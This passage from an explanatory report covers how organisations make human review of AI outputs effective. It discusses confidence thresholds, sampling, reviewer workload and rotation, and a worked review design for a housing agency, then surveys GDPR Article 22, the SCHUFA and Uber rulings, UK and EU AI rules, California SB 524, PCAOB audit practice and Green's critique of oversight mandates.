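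Some systems report high confidence for most items, including many they get wrong. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), a model labelling texts for empathy gave 78 per cent of items a confidence of at least 0.9. Only 38.3 per cent of those labels were right, hardly better than the task's base rate of 37.1 per cent. An organisation that sent only the low-confidence items to people would have accepted most of the wrong labels unread.

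A very strict threshold avoids this but saves little work. The system in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), which looks for defects in industrial surfaces, referred 87.78 per cent of images to people, although it had misclassified only two. It correctly classified all 33 images that it accepted automatically, but with so few images, its true accuracy on those it accepts could be as low as 89 per cent.

Checking a random sample of the accepted items can catch high-confidence errors that no threshold would reveal. Suppose the housing agency's software accepts 7,800 labels, and a clerk labels 300 of those requests without seeing the AI's answers. If 6 of the AI's labels are wrong, about 156 of the 7,800 are probably wrong, with a plausible range of about 60 to 340. Even if she found no errors, about 1 per cent could still be wrong, or nearly 80 requests. Checking the sample corrects only the errors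 in it, so the agency has to act on a bad result, for example by raising the threshold.

Managers need more than accuracy on the items such a system accepts to judge how well it works. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that they also see the share of items sent to people, the reviewers' workload, and the rate of critical errors among accepted items. It adds that developers should choose the threshold on one set of documents and test it once on another.

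### Accountability, reasons, workload and rotation

Managers can also change the rules reviewers work under. Experiments have tested some of these changes, but support for the others comes mainly from advice or workplace records.

| Measure | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stressing personal responsibility | Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment | No significant effect on checking |
| Warning that the AI makes errors | The same experiment | More checking |
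| Paying for accuracy | Mazes (Vasconcelos) and emissions figures (Beck and colleagues) | Mattered in the mazes, made no difference with the figures |
| Breaks | Mackworth's clock test | A 30-minute break restored performance |
| Limits on workload | Records from a software company and Anthropic's command study | Consistent with a benefit, but neither tested a limit |
| Rotation | Recommended by Mitchell and colleagues | Their paper reports no trial |
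| Written reasons for each decision | See below | Uncertain |

Kupfer and colleagues emphasised responsibility, which is only one form of accountability. A reviewer may behave differently if she knows that someone will recheck a sample of her work and discuss the mistakes with her. Such feedback may have helped in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, but the experiment could not separate its effect from that of practice.

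An organisation could test a workload limit by randomly giving some reviewers 50 items a day and others 200, then comparing how many seeded errors each group catches.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating people between tasks and training them to recognise fatigue. Mackworth's result partly supports rotation, but resting from watching a pointer is different from switching between two kinds of document review. Too much rotation could also leave no reviewer who knows the offices' habits.

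Requiring written reasons seems similar to cognitive forcing. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites earlier research as showing that people over-rely less when they have to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. It appears to be describing the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, but the forcing designs in that experiment did not ask people to do this, so it is weak support for requiring reasons.

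Requiring a written reason only for rejections could discourage corrections, because the clerk could accept a label with a click but would have to write a sentence to reject it. Participants in the emissions experiment similarly rejected fewer figures when they had to type the right value. The agency could instead ask for a short reason on a random tenth of all decisions, including approvals. For an extracted figure, the reason could be the page and column where the clerk found it, which a second person can verify.

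### A combined design for the quarterly report

The housing agency could combine several of these measures. Suppose each of its forty PDFs contains 25 figures, five of which feed the report's headline totals, and tenants make 9,300 repair requests in the quarter. The agency would replace the assumed volumes and times below with its own.

| Task | Items | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type the headline figures from the PDFs without seeing the AI's | 200 | 20 seconds | 1.1 |
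| Check other figures that fail an automatic test | 80 | 30 seconds | 0.7 |
| Type a random sample of the remaining figures | 100 | 20 seconds | 0.6 |
| Label requests that mention heating, gas or electricity | 900 | 20 seconds | 5.0 |
| Label other requests with low AI confidence | 600 | 20 seconds | 3.3 |
| Label a random sample of the remaining 7,800 requests | 300 | 20 seconds | 1.7 |
| Label seeded requests | 50 | 20 seconds | 0.3 |
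| Settle disagreements (a second person) | 200 | 1 minute | 3.3 |
| Recalculate the headline totals and waiting times | – | – | 3.0 |
| Check claims in the draft against their sources | 60 | 3 minutes | 3.0 |
| **Total** | | | **22.0** |

Checking every figure and every request would take about 57 hours, not counting review of the analysis or the draft. In this design, the same two stages take 16 hours, including time to settle disagreements.

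Because the clerk labels each request before seeing the AI's label, the seeds here are copies of closed requests whose correct label two experienced colleagues have already agreed on. They measure how often the clerk labels such requests correctly. To measure how well she catches wrong suggestions, the agency would plant errors among the 80 flagged figures, where she sees the AI's value.

She also works on the requests every day, because a tenant without heating can't wait for the quarterly report. Over 65 working days, the 1,850 requests come to about 28 a day, which take her less than ten minutes. Vigilance researchers usually see attention decline in longer sessions than that. The agency can raise the limit if the queue grows, but it should add staff time rather than just ask her to work faster.

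When the reviewer and the AI disagree, a second person decides from the tenant's message or the PDF, and should not see which answer came from the AI. The analyst who recalculates the totals starts from the questions the report is meant to answer and doesn't read the AI's explanation, because it may rest on the same misreading as the AI's result.

Software first confirms that every number in the draft matches its table and that every office is included. A reviewer then checks about 60 claims, each linked to its source. Someone who knows the contractors reads any sentence that explains why waits rose or fell. Just before publication, software compares the live page with the approved file.

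If 2 per cent of the 7,800 confident labels are wrong, the random sample will correct about 6 of them and about 150 will still get through. One of these might be on a message such as "the children are sleeping in their coats", which describes a flat without heating but contains none of the words that send a request to the clerk. If the sample turns up a message like this, the agency can search the other requests for similar wording.

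The times and error rates are guesses, and the parts may work less well together than they did in separate studies. For one quarter, the agency could pay an outsider to independently type all 1,000 figures and label 1,000 random requests, which would take about 11 hours. Comparing the results with the reviewed data, and checking any differences against the originals, would show which kinds of error reviewers had missed and how to allocate the next quarter's 22 hours.

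## What laws, courts and auditors count as real review

An organisation that measures how many errors its reviewers catch does more than most laws require. Courts and regulators usually ask whether a person took a real part in a decision, because stricter rules apply to decisions a machine makes alone.

### When a decision counts as automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must also let the person ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

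The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation could have someone click "approve" on every decision. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators, tried to close it in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017). Under the guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them. Review must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The regulators also told organisations to record how far people are involved and at what stage.

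This test covers much of what a reviewer needs, but it does not mention enough time to read each case.

Article 22 does not apply to the totals in the housing agency's quarterly report, because they are not decisions about any particular tenant. It could apply to the "urgent" and "routine" labels, because a wrong one can leave a family without heating. If a court considered that effect significant enough, having a clerk accept every label without checking it would not exempt the decisions from Article 22.

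The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), widened the rule in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that its customers made the actual decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The CJEU held in its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) that producing a score is itself an automated decision when the score plays "a determining role" in granting credit.

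The judges worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by treating its score as a preparatory step. The applicant might then get no explanation, because SCHUFA would not owe her one and the bank generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling suggests that putting a person at the last step does not help much if that person nearly always follows the machine. However, the judges gave no percentage, and a high rate of agreement is ambiguous. Bank staff who carefully assess each applicant might agree with an accurate score about as often as staff who read nothing, so a bank would need evidence of what its staff did to show the difference.

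### What Uber could not show

Uber lacked that evidence in a case that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided in April 2023. Drivers backed by the App Drivers & Couriers Union had sued Uber and a rival, Ola, for information about their algorithms. In 2021, a lower court accepted Uber's account of its human review because the drivers had not contested it, according to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021).

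One of the three appeal rulings concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had permanently deactivated for alleged fraud. According to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said its software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the final decision, and internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information.

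That process is better on paper than what many organisations have, but for three of the drivers, Uber did not explain how its staff had influenced the decision, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. The judges concluded that Uber had not shown its Kraków team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the words of WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The judges also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had spoken to a driver before deciding whether to make a suspension permanent.

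The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating his account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

Uber's staff may have studied the other three cases closely or approved them in seconds. The court could not tell which, and that counted against Uber. The interview was better evidence because it let the driver give the reviewer information the software did not have. But it showed only that a person took part. The interviewer could still have reached the wrong conclusion, so a company can pass this test even if its reviewers miss many errors.

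Human involvement can also reduce a person's rights. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber and Ola rulings, explains that the Amsterdam court limited the right to information about an algorithm's logic to solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers the broader reading that Austria's privacy regulator adopted in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company whose reviewer catches few errors may owe the people affected less explanation than a company with no reviewer.

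The Dutch privacy regulator has since fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations, which PPC Land (2026) dates to 2018–2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by the French regulator CNIL, which cooperated on the case, reports that the Dutch regulator found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low ratings.

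Uber disputes this. According to the Reuters report carried by Euronext, the company said that suspensions were usually brief, that staff reviewed suspected fraud before any permanent deactivation, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company plans to appeal. Whatever happens on appeal, the regulator's reasoning makes the timing of review important, because a person who looks at a case a week after the software has suspended a driver cannot prevent the loss of that week's income.

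Some decisions, such as Uber's ride offers, are too numerous for people to realistically review each one beforehand. In a claim against Uber published on Rechtspraak, the Dutch judiciary's website, a foundation argues that the company also breaches Article 22 when its software sets drivers' pay and allocates rides. The Article 29 Working Party accepted that volume can make routine human involvement impractical, but an organisation then has to show that one of the exceptions applies, and the foundation denies that any does.

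### Britain's definition

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten this part of it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate or predict things about a person. Ministers can add detail through regulations.

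The Act also relaxes the general ban. Since February 2026, British organisations have been able to automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and let them respond, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The relaxed ban gives organisations less reason to add a token reviewer, because they can often automate a decision openly and offer human review to those who object, although people can object only to errors they notice.

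The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, put its guidance on AI and data protection under review when the Act passed. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh the system's recommendation and consider other factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This is sensible because a high approval rate becomes a reason to ask for evidence, not proof of rubber-stamping.

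### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates the system's design as well as the decision. Article 14 requires developers of "high-risk" AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also explicitly requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

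Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal. In Skitka's experiments, teaching people about it reduced one type of error but not the other, and Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Its most specific requirement covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation is important because a second checker who works alongside the first may add little.

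None of these duties applies yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

Most internal reporting pipelines are not high-risk systems and will not have to comply with Article 14 even then. The list of high-risk uses does not include copying figures from PDFs, totalling them or drafting a quarterly report. Even in a listed field, a system that only does a narrow procedural or preparatory task can be exempt, unless it profiles people. If the housing agency used AI to decide who qualified for housing assistance, that system would probably be high-risk.

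### California's rule on first drafts

California's SB 524, in force since 1 January 2026, covers police reports that officers write wholly or partly with AI. Each report must disclose the use of AI and name the program. The officer must sign to confirm that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police department must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report, along with a record of who used the AI and which footage the AI drew on.

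The signature adds little, since Draft One already asked officers to acknowledge that they had reviewed its text. EFF reports that on at least three occasions, a software bug let officers bypass the features meant to stop them from submitting unread reports. Keeping the first draft is much more useful because it lets an auditor see what the officer changed.

However, the law does not require anyone to make that comparison. Draft One kept no drafts when the bill was before the legislature, so EFF argued that the bill would bar police from using it unless the product changed. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, are stricter and refuse to accept any police narrative produced with AI.

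### How auditors test a manager's review

Companies often rely on a manager to check figures for mistakes. In the United States, auditors test such reviews under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). In a 2013 practice alert, *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting*, the PCAOB's staff warned that confirming that a manager signed off provides little or no evidence by itself that the review is effective.

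Suppose a finance manager at the housing agency compares each office's quarterly repair spending with its budget. An auditor following the PCAOB's approach would want to know what she compared, how large a difference made her investigate, and what she did about it.

| Question | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| What did she compare? | Her signature on the spending report | The spending and budget figures she used, with tests that both were complete and accurate |
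| When did she follow up? | "If anything looked unusual" | A written threshold, and a list of the offices that exceeded it |
| What did she do? | An email that says "fine" | Her questions, the invoices she received and the correction she made |

A review threshold can let a large total error through even if the reviewer applies it perfectly. If she investigates only differences above £50,000, forty offices could each overstate their spending by £40,000 without being questioned, and the total would be £1.6 million too high. Statistical offices face the same problem when many small errors in the same direction each score below the limit for review.

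The auditor also has to test the report the manager relied on. If an AI system extracted the spending figures and left out an office, carefully comparing the other 39 would not fix the total. Likewise, a manager who asks why spending rose and accepts a paragraph from the system that produced the figures has a record of following up, but has not checked the explanation against the invoices.

These tests come closer than the GDPR's to measuring whether review works, particularly when the auditor repeats the manager's comparison and checks for missed errors. They still don't measure what share of errors the reviewer catches. In a quarter with no errors, even a perfect reviewer has no corrections to show, so the auditor must rely on evidence of the comparison itself.

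In July 2024, PCAOB staff published an update on their conversations with audit firms and companies about generative AI. The firms stressed that people remained responsible for work done with AI and had to supervise it. The update described current practice but set no new test for that supervision, so the older questions about comparisons, thresholds and follow-up remain the best guide.

### Does requiring oversight make things worse?

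Ben Green thinks many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, some of which restrict decisions made without a person, some of which require that people be free to overrule the algorithm, and some of which require that their involvement be meaningful. Green argues that all of these assume people can reliably judge an algorithm's output and correct its mistakes, and that the evidence does not support this assumption.

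His second point is that if people cannot do the task, requiring them to do it makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt without making it safe. The rule therefore legitimises systems that might otherwise have failed scrutiny. It also shifts responsibility away from the people who chose them, because the agency and the company that sold the software can blame the employee who approved the output when something goes wrong.

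Green proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm for a decision, it should have to justify using one at all and present evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review and approve the agency's case.

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists several reasons to involve people besides correcting errors, including giving reasons for a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and slowing a process down. The Uber driver's interview had some value of this kind even if it never changed a decision. But the paper also calls on lawmakers to specify which role they expect a person to play and to support that role, so it gives an agency little justification for simply adding an approver.

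A second objection is that Green is too pessimistic about how well people can review. The transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes removed 94 per cent of the errors. This is a good argument against assuming that review always fails, but it doesn't weaken his proposal, because those hospitals had the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce.

A more serious problem with the proposal is that public approval takes time. If people make more mistakes working alone than with a flawed algorithm, the delay does harm too. Publicly reviewing every tool that copies figures into a table would be excessive.

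Green's point about incentives is harder to answer. Under Article 22, an organisation gains a legal advantage by showing that a person took part, but no further advantage by showing that the person catches errors. Requiring evidence of this before deployment would change that incentive, and for small tasks the test need not take long. The housing agency's clerk could check 300 closed repair requests, some seeded with errors, in less than two hours.
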